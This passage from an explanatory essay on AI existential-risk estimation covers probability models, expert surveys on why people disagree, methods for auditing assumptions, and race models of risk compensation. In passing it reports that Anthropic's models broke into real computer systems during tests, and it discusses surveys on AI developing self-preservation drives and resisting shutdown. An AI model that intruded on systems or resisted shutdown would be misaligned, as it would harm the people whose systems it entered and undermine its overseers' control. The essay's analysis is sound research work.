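A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges this, noting that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, he later modelled the risk the way the 74% calculation does, as a set of conditions, any one of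 which could cause catastrophe.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the related complaint that Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe rather than whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. His calculation counts a world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 only by luck as a success, even if the danger continues.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should stop estimating the probability of an outcome by breaking it into a chain of steps. Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had used it to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, which means freezing your body after death in the hope that someone can revive you. He wanted the answer to be yes, and before building the model he chose the probability that would persuade him. In his experience, listing the steps makes people think about each one and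 helps them avoid assuming that a plan will go smoothly. Guessing the total probability directly can also mislead, because, as Carlsmith points out, a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

### Why a list of safeguards can overstate it

*AI Survival Stories* assumes that AI will destroy humanity unless one of the safeguards it lists prevents this. Cappelen and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive. But who has to argue first doesn't affect how likely catastrophe is.

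Four safeguards may also be too few. For example, powerful AIs with conflicting goals might restrain one another, even if none is aligned and people can't oversee them. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there could be other ways to survive, and leave readers to add them. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 20% chance of holding would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the opening example from 41% to 33%.

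The number of safeguards listed affects the estimated risk, just as the number of steps does in a chain. If people give each safeguard a 20% chance of working, however many are listed, the estimated risk is 41% with four safeguards and 17% with eight. An optimist can therefore lower the estimate by splitting "alignment" into several methods, and a pessimist can raise it by merging them.

Listing many routes to catastrophe can exaggerate the risk even more. TFD, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, warns in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that small overestimates add up. If ten routes that can't happen together seem to have a 5% chance each, the total is 50%, but if the true figure is 2% each, the total is 20%. TFD adds that people rarely do this sum and just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, so nobody can check their estimates.

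### Combining separate pathways

A fair total has to include every route to catastrophe without counting any of them twice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine pathways that begin with misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, careless organisations or competition between developers. They don't estimate the risk, but they do show how to put an estimate together:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

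E is any permanent loss: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent end of meaningful human influence. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without C, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back.

Suppose C has a 10% chance and Q is 70%. Catastrophes then contribute 10% × 30%, or 3%, to the total. If there is also a 4% chance of losing control gradually, the total is 7%. A chain of steps that requires a sudden disaster would leave out the 4%, which is more than half of the total.

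Q, the chance of recovery after C, can be misleading on its own. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance of C from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters that people would have recovered from, and Q falls from 70% to 50%. Recovery from the remaining disasters is less likely, but their contribution to the total risk has fallen from 3% to 2.5%.

Sienicki and Sienicki also reject multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one score for every pathway. An AI with no autonomy would then score zero, even though someone could still use its answers to do great harm.

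Adding the probabilities of different pathways to catastrophe can overstate the total risk, because the pathways may overlap. If misuse and misaligned AI each have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the combined risk is 20% if they never both cause one, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they always occur together. Safeguards that look separate may also depend on the same institutions or infrastructure. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always fail together.

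A complete chain of steps and a complete list of safeguards should give the same total if they use the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. In the opening example, the six steps give 26%. Suppose there is also a 9% chance of catastrophe by some other route when the steps don't all happen. That adds 0.74 × 9%, for a total of 33%. The four safeguards give 41%, but suppose there is a 20% chance that something else prevents catastrophe when they all fail. The total is then 0.41 × 80%, which is also 33%. Someone who gets two different totals has made contradictory estimates and needs to revise at least one of them.

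## Do different frames explain why experts disagree?

Two people can each make consistent estimates and still end up far apart. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two well-known computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. They may be reasoning from different modelling frames, but there are other possible explanations, and each should leave its own traces:

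| What the experts differ in | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Their estimates converge once they understand each other's arguments |
| Evidence about the next few years | The answer to some near-term question would remove most of the gap |
| Starting probabilities | New evidence moves them in the same direction but leaves them apart |
| Values | They agree about the risk but not about what to do |
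| Modelling frames | They agree about what AI will be able to do but not about what will follow |

The studies so far suggest that differences in knowledge, near-term evidence and values are not the main reason experts disagree, at least among people who have thought hard about the subject. They provide much less evidence on whether the disagreement comes from different frames or different starting probabilities.

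### Two clusters of belief

Field surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

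The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. About 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The tool-or-agent question also separated the professions less than some others did. These are the average ratings, where 5 means strong agreement:

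| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives, but far less likely to think that people could always switch the AI off. This suggests the two groups disagree more about control than about whether AI will behave like an agent. However, there were probably only seven safety researchers, since every average for them is a multiple of one seventh.

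Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

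### What the clusters can't show

Seeing AI as a tool may make people less worried, but the same clusters could arise in other ways:

- Someone who already thinks the fears are exaggerated may adopt the tool picture because it supports that view.
- People who worry about AI may go into safety research, learn its vocabulary there and meet colleagues who talk about AI as an agent.
- One temperament may shape the answers to many separate questions. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* suggests this, giving trust in formal arguments over accumulated practice as an example, but offers no data.

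Suppose half of all experts have many friends in AI safety. In that half, 80% see AI as an agent and 80% are worried, but neither view affects the other. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Overall, 68% of the experts who see AI as an agent are worried, compared with 32% of the rest. A survey would find two clusters, but persuading someone that AI is an agent wouldn't make them more worried.

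An experiment could settle the direction of causation, and Field included a small one. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. The warnings made no clear difference to the experts' views. This counts a little against the idea that ignorance causes scepticism, but a five-minute passage is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

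### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of knowledge much more thoroughly in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and other specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and questioning one another on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

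Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing response from governments and the public.

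By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the gap. But the institute had chosen sceptics who, after discussing the risk of extinction with experts in an earlier tournament, still put it below 1%. People who were easier to persuade would not have qualified, so the result is little evidence about newcomers, who may include many of Field's respondents.

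#### Would the next few years settle it?

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

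To see what such a small reduction means, suppose two people agree that the risk is 25% if AI gains this ability and zero if it doesn't. One thinks AI has an 80% chance of gaining it, and so estimates the risk at 20%. The other puts the chance at 4% and the risk at 1%. They share a model and disagree only about one parameter, so learning whether AI gains the ability would remove the whole gap between their estimates.

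Now suppose they both give the ability a 20% chance, but start with risk estimates of 25% and 1%. If the ability appears, their estimates rise to 45% and 5%. If it doesn't, they fall to 20% and zero. The gap has a 20% chance of being 40 points and an 80% chance of being 20, which averages 24, the same as at the start. When two people agree on how likely each outcome is, the average gap always equals the current one, unless an outcome would reverse which of them has the higher estimate.

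A reduction of only 5% therefore suggests that the two groups mostly weren't disagreeing about how these near-term questions would turn out. Learning the answers could still change their views.

The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. We would expect this difference if the groups had different models in mind, but it can also arise between people with the same model, because someone who is already sure of one step in an argument has little to learn from questions about it.

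#### What explains the rest?

Rosenberg and colleagues attributed much of the remaining gap to longer-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

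The sceptics' and concerned participants' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

Part of the original gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe, which required either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A future in which people survived but permanently lost control to AI wouldn't count. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. The gap was still large, but it fell from about 170-fold to 32-fold.

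Rosenberg and colleagues also thought the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to such arguments.

The two groups may simply have different starting probabilities. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics should go from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. For the sceptics to reach even 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely, rather than ten.

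But an expert's starting probability can depend on what they compare AI with. Comparing it with earlier technologies treats it as something people use, while comparing it with the arrival of humans treats it as a competitor. The choice of comparison is a structural assumption, so some apparent differences in starting probabilities may be differences in frames.

Social influence may matter too. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, but it could also come from a wish to fit in.

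Differences in values seem less important. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated study of podcast debates, also concluded that disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral. Values matter more when people decide what to do about a risk, so someone with a low estimate may still want strong precautions. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Do they disagree about AI or about its effects?

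The institute has since found a more direct way to separate these disagreements. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% with slow AI progress and 6% with rapid progress. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, they will forecast growth of 2.4% and 4%, and they disagree only about how fast AI will progress. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 10% chance and still expect 2% growth with slow progress, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 12%. They will forecast 2.1% and 3%, and they disagree only about how rapid progress would affect growth.

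Disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.3% of the total variance in the economists' forecasts of American growth in 2030, and disagreement about its effects accounted for 16.1%. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The method understates disagreement about AI progress, because Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts their disagreement as one about effects. But the economists' median growth forecasts for these two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation from the published medians and quartiles suggests that separating the scenarios would reclassify less than 2 of the 16.1 points,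 so the main conclusion would still hold.

We would expect this pattern if frames drive the disagreement, but it doesn't prove that they do. Two economists could use the same equations and disagree because they chose different values for the elasticity of substitution. The pattern also concerns economic growth, and people may disagree about extinction for other reasons.

For catastrophes, the pace of progress seems to matter more. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June that asked about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. If two experts accepted both figures, disagreement about progress could make their estimates differ by at most a factor of five. The factor of about 170 in 2023 would need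 some further explanation, though it was for a more extreme outcome. Forecasters in the 2026 survey also disagreed about how far institutions adapt, specifically whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

People do respond to evidence, however. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two surveys of the same panel, nine months apart, on how large an effect AI will have on society by 2040. The surveys used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by more than half. But the question was about the size of AI's impact, and people can agree that it will be huge without agreeing that it will be dangerous.

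### Two rival groups write an article together

In July 2025, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, attended a workshop with Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Both teams published their points of agreement that November in Asterisk, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

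Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until what they call "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exists. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. Both also think that if people built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

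This concession is smaller than it sounds, because it follows largely from the definition of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that unreliability and the difficulty of adapting to real workplaces will slow AI down, but a system that meets the definition has already overcome much of this.

The groups still disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. When they wrote the article, the median forecasts of three AI 2027 authors were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can't develop strong AGI in the laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from real-world use, which limits the pace of development. The groups also disagree about how well test scores predict practical usefulness, and about whether people could control strong AGI without first solving alignment.

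#### How the shared expectations look in December 2026

The groups thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and progress has been at least that fast. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests the groups named, when it launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

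They also expected AI to spread gradually through the economy. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that workplace use is rising gradually. Their view that alignment remained unsolved has held up too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and judged the behaviour misaligned.

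One expectation the two groups shared has already failed in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Both thought AI would probably still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). People may still choose the problems, and laboratory science also needs physical experiments, but these proofs are much more than either group expected so soon.

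They also thought AI would speed up research before strong AGI, but not dramatically. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but it's hard to tell whether that counts as dramatic, because the article doesn't define "dramatically".

#### The same evidence, read two ways

Even a clear surprise may not settle the argument. An AI 2027 author can treat the new proofs as a sign that strong AGI is close, while Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect its effects to come slowly. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that a disappointing model shouldn't persuade people of their view and a breakthrough shouldn't lead them to reject it.

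Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", describe worldviews as tight bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", was surprised that their essay hardly mentioned AI improving itself, which was central to his own argument. They had left it out because they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better design wouldn't remove them. This is some of the clearest evidence that frames matter, since both sides are discussing the same possibility but only one thinks the conclusion depends on it.

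Their view is still testable. In the joint article, they accept that it will have failed if strong AGI is both developed and deployed within the next decade.

### Unstated assumptions in 81 papers

Researchers can also look for frames in what experts write. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, with at least two of the three reading each paper. They found several assumptions that the papers often took for granted:

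- Success at games and tests shows that AI is becoming generally capable.
- Consciousness or self-awareness will emerge as algorithms become more powerful.
- AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate.
- AI develops by itself, with little influence from companies, politics, or supplies of chips and electricity.

Bareis and colleagues thought the last of these assumptions was especially widespread. Almost none of the papers discussed the material and social conditions that AI depends on. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow progress. The review uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" to describe how common the other assumptions are, which makes them hard to compare.

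Bareis and colleagues have their own frame, in which speculation about AI should start from present conditions, such as disputes over chips, the cost of climate change and the power of large technology companies. They want to shift attention from the worst possible outcomes to how people build and use AI now. They call the feared futures "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

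Someone who defends research on existential risk could reply that advanced AI might change present institutions. A model that holds them fixed can't represent that change, just as the ore model without efficiency gains couldn't give the answer "never". Some of the missing constraints would also affect the date of a catastrophe more than its likelihood. If a shortage of chips halved the growth rate of computing power, a level that was ten years away would be twenty years away. And AI wouldn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, since the argument that it will seek power requires only that it plans and pursues goals.

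The defender could also object to the choice of papers. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases, and they acknowledge that this missed some views, particularly those of critics. Such a search would also tend to miss reports such as Carlsmith's, which considers commercial incentives, product recalls and new laws.

Even so, a paper that predicts when AI will escape control should consider where the chips will come from. But an omission matters only if correcting it would change the conclusion. The MIT group tested for this by adding suburbs to the *Urban Dynamics* model. Bareis and colleagues didn't run such a test on the arguments they reviewed, so we can't tell from their work which conclusions depend on the missing assumptions.

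## How can a researcher find the assumption an argument rests on?

Reading many papers, as Bareis and colleagues did, shows which assumptions are common, but not which ones a particular argument needs. A researcher can look for those in six steps, which work for arguments in prose as well as for equations:

1. Write the argument as numbered premises leading to a conclusion.
2. List every quantity that the premises mention or imply.
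3. Mark the quantities that stay constant throughout.
4. Ask which people, institutions or AI systems could respond to what happens, but don't.
5. Ask which outcomes the argument could never produce, whatever numbers went into it.
6. Replace one assumption with its best rival and work through the argument again.

The first five steps only identify candidate assumptions. The sixth, a structural sensitivity analysis, shows whether the conclusion depends on a given candidate.

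### A short example

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, carried out the first step on three arguments that often appear in the press. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Slightly shortened, their version runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future.
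2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues separated the premises so they could ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harm. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems.

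That last point shows that the second premise may treat the total time legislators spend on AI as fixed. Suppose they spend 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harm. If the total stays at 100 and extinction takes up 30 hours, present harm gets only 70. But if worry about extinction persuades them to spend 150 hours on AI, and extinction still takes up 30, present harm gets 120. The argument works if the total is fixed but can fail if it grows, so its supporters need evidence about how legislators spend their time.

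### Where the steps come from

Philosophers have long written arguments out as numbered premises. This risks producing a version of the argument that nobody believes. Swoboda and colleagues accept some of this risk because they wanted to set out a plausible line of thought rather than an exact account of any one critic's views.

In his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport advised people to state a view so well that its holder accepts their version before they criticise it. He also advised them to say under what conditions the view would be true. This second step can be more useful for finding a modelling frame, because the conditions often include the missing assumption. For example, someone who expects a shortage of chips to hold AI back might tell an opponent, "You'd be right if small experiments could replace large ones."

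Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. A 2009 US government handbook tells them to write down their conclusion, list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions, and then challenge each item. In one of its examples, the 2002 search for a sniper around Washington, investigators expected a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were a man and a teenage boy, both black, in a blue car.

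Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, is a way to narrow a long list of assumptions to the ones worth worrying about. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change without it, and vulnerable if events could plausibly make it false during the life of the plan. Planners then choose signposts, which are events that would indicate that an assumption is failing.

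Asking who could respond has a precedent in economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that a model based on people's past behaviour may fail when a government uses it to choose a new policy, because the policy will change how people behave. The case for racing to build advanced AI can make a similar mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes that case as a prisoner's dilemma between countries. One of its objections is that racing makes the other country more likely to race.

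### Do these techniques improve judgement?

There is little controlled evidence on the key assumptions check or assumption-based planning themselves. Results for related techniques are mixed.

One of the best-known methods is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts fill in a table showing how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned this method with colleagues who used no particular method. The newly trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%.

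Asking people to imagine the opposite result did better in a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Students told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the study that agreed with them. Asking students whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed this bias. Of these techniques, this one is the closest to replacing an assumption with its rival.

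Imagining an opponent's point of view can backfire. In 2019 Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker reported three experiments in which 2,734 people wrote arguments for a view they rejected. Those who imagined someone who held the view as they wrote became less open to it than those who just wrote the arguments. *Why They Disagree* cites another experiment, in which people became less open to opposing arguments after learning how differently their opponent thought.

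None of these experiments involved finding structural assumptions in a model, so they are only indirect evidence. They suggest concentrating more on the rival assumption than on the person who holds it. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate showed that passing Rapoport's test doesn't guarantee agreement.

### Can language models find the missing premises?

In *Why They Disagree*, first published in December 2025, three management researchers automated the first step. They used 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-interview series whose guests often discuss AI. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, identified the conclusions and listed the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and picked the better one or combined them. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

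The models sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, with forecasts as a separate kind of factual premise. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but left unstated, assuming the argument was meant to be coherent. For example, Yann LeCun called extinction scenarios implausible, partly because decades of small improvements had made jet engines safe. The models added the causal premise his argument needs, that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be the last would reject that premise.

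For each pair of optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, the researchers then looked for where the reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their causal assumptions. Optimists tended to think designers can determine how an advanced AI will behave, while pessimists expected behaviour that no designer could anticipate. Guests usually stated their forecasts but not the causal premises behind them. On jobs, they argued openly about whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. Moral differences were minor on both topics.

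All three models agreed at least 75% of the time on every task, though models can agree because they share a mistake. The researchers therefore had two doctoral students check the arguments extracted from 30 summaries. In the November 2025 results, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and the students found some arguments that the models had missed. In June 2026, after the researchers had revised the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries. But language models had written those summaries, so this check couldn't catch anything lost between the interview and the summary.

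The method is promising for finding gaps between premises. It is less suited to finding a quantity that an argument holds constant, because an argument can be coherent even if it assumes that nobody responds to anything.

### A full audit: does safety research make an AI race safer?

It seems obvious that safety research would make a race to build powerful AI less dangerous. As numbered premises, the argument is:

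1. Several developers are racing to build powerful AI.
2. The faster they go, the greater the risk of catastrophe.
3. Safety research reduces the risk at any given speed.
4. Therefore safety research makes the race safer.

The argument involves the number of racers, their speed, the amount of safety research, the risk at each speed and, by implication, the prize for winning. Only the research and the risk change. The racers could respond to a lower risk by going faster, but the argument holds their speed fixed, which rules out the possibility that successful safety research leaves the race as dangerous as before, or more so.

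So we replace the assumption that speed is constant with one that lets racers speed up in response to safety research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and is proportional to speed, and the research halves the risk at any given speed. If nobody speeds up, the risk falls to 5%. If the racers go twice as fast, it returns to 10%.

How much they speed up depends on what extra speed is worth to them. Suppose each racer weighs the gain from speed against the expected loss from a catastrophe:

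| What speed is worth to a racer | Speed after the research | Risk after the research |
|---|---|---|
| Racers can't change speed | Unchanged | 5% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the last | 1.4 times | 7.1% |
| Each doubling is worth the same | 2 times | 10% |
| Each doubling is worth 41% more than the last | 4 times | 20% |

In the third row, the gain from speed s is v × ln s, and the expected loss is k × s × L, where k is the risk per unit of speed and L is the size of the loss. The racer speeds up until the extra gain, v / s, equals the extra loss, kL. The risk, k × s, is then v / L. Research lowers k, but the risk doesn't change because v / L doesn't depend on k.

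#### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Economists call this response risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied it in a draft paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous new technology. The speed of research is fixed in their model, so the states respond by deploying riskier versions.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster. At the top level, the technology is safe and wins the race. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states.

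Stafford and colleagues prove that when both states are at the middle level, making the powerful version safer can increase the total risk. If the powerful version is dangerous enough, both states use the weaker one. Once its risk falls below a threshold, both switch to it, and the total risk jumps. Making it safer still then lowers the total risk. The proof assumes that the weaker version is fairly safe and moderately effective, and that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

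In the examples they chart, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. Using the same values, we can calculate the chance that a race between tied states ends in disaster:

| Risk from each use of the powerful version | Total risk, mild rivals (e = 0.3) | Total risk, bitter rivals (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
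| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Suppose research cuts the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 20%. Between mild rivals, this raises the total risk from 8.7% to 21%, because they switch from the weaker version to the powerful one. Research would have to cut the powerful version's risk below about 8.3% to make their race safer than it was at the start. Between bitter rivals, the same research lowers the total risk from 26.3% to 21%, because they were already using the powerful version. Enmity never makes the race safer, but bitter rivals are less cautious to begin with, so safety research reduces their caution less.

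Stafford and colleagues proved this result only for tied states. Their calculations over a wide range of values show the same pattern when one state is ahead. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings can reduce the risk substantially.

The gap between the racers also matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with little chance of winning holds back, so catching up can raise the risk. But a bitter rival that is only slightly behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, in which case catching up lowers the risk.

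#### When racers choose their speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets speed itself respond. Three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and then stick to it. Going slower gives safety research more time. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risks added together, by at least:

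Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving a month earlier improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum reduction is about 0.083. If a rule set the same speed for all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay, because no company would lose ground to the others.

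In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Safety research still helps in this model, but much less than a speed limit for all companies, which would cut the risk to about 6% without any improvement in research. If only one company slowed to that speed, the risk would be 57%.

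These figures depend on invented inputs, and Gan set κ so that the companies would choose to spend 50% on capabilities in the first place. The model also assumes that the companies keep their discoveries private. If they all published everything immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Real companies would publish late, keep some work private and help foreign rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a narrower bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

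#### When racers can wait for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, faster safety progress, relative to the companies' top speed, makes mutual restraint an equilibrium in more cases and mutual racing an equilibrium in fewer. The two companies can change speed at any moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety.

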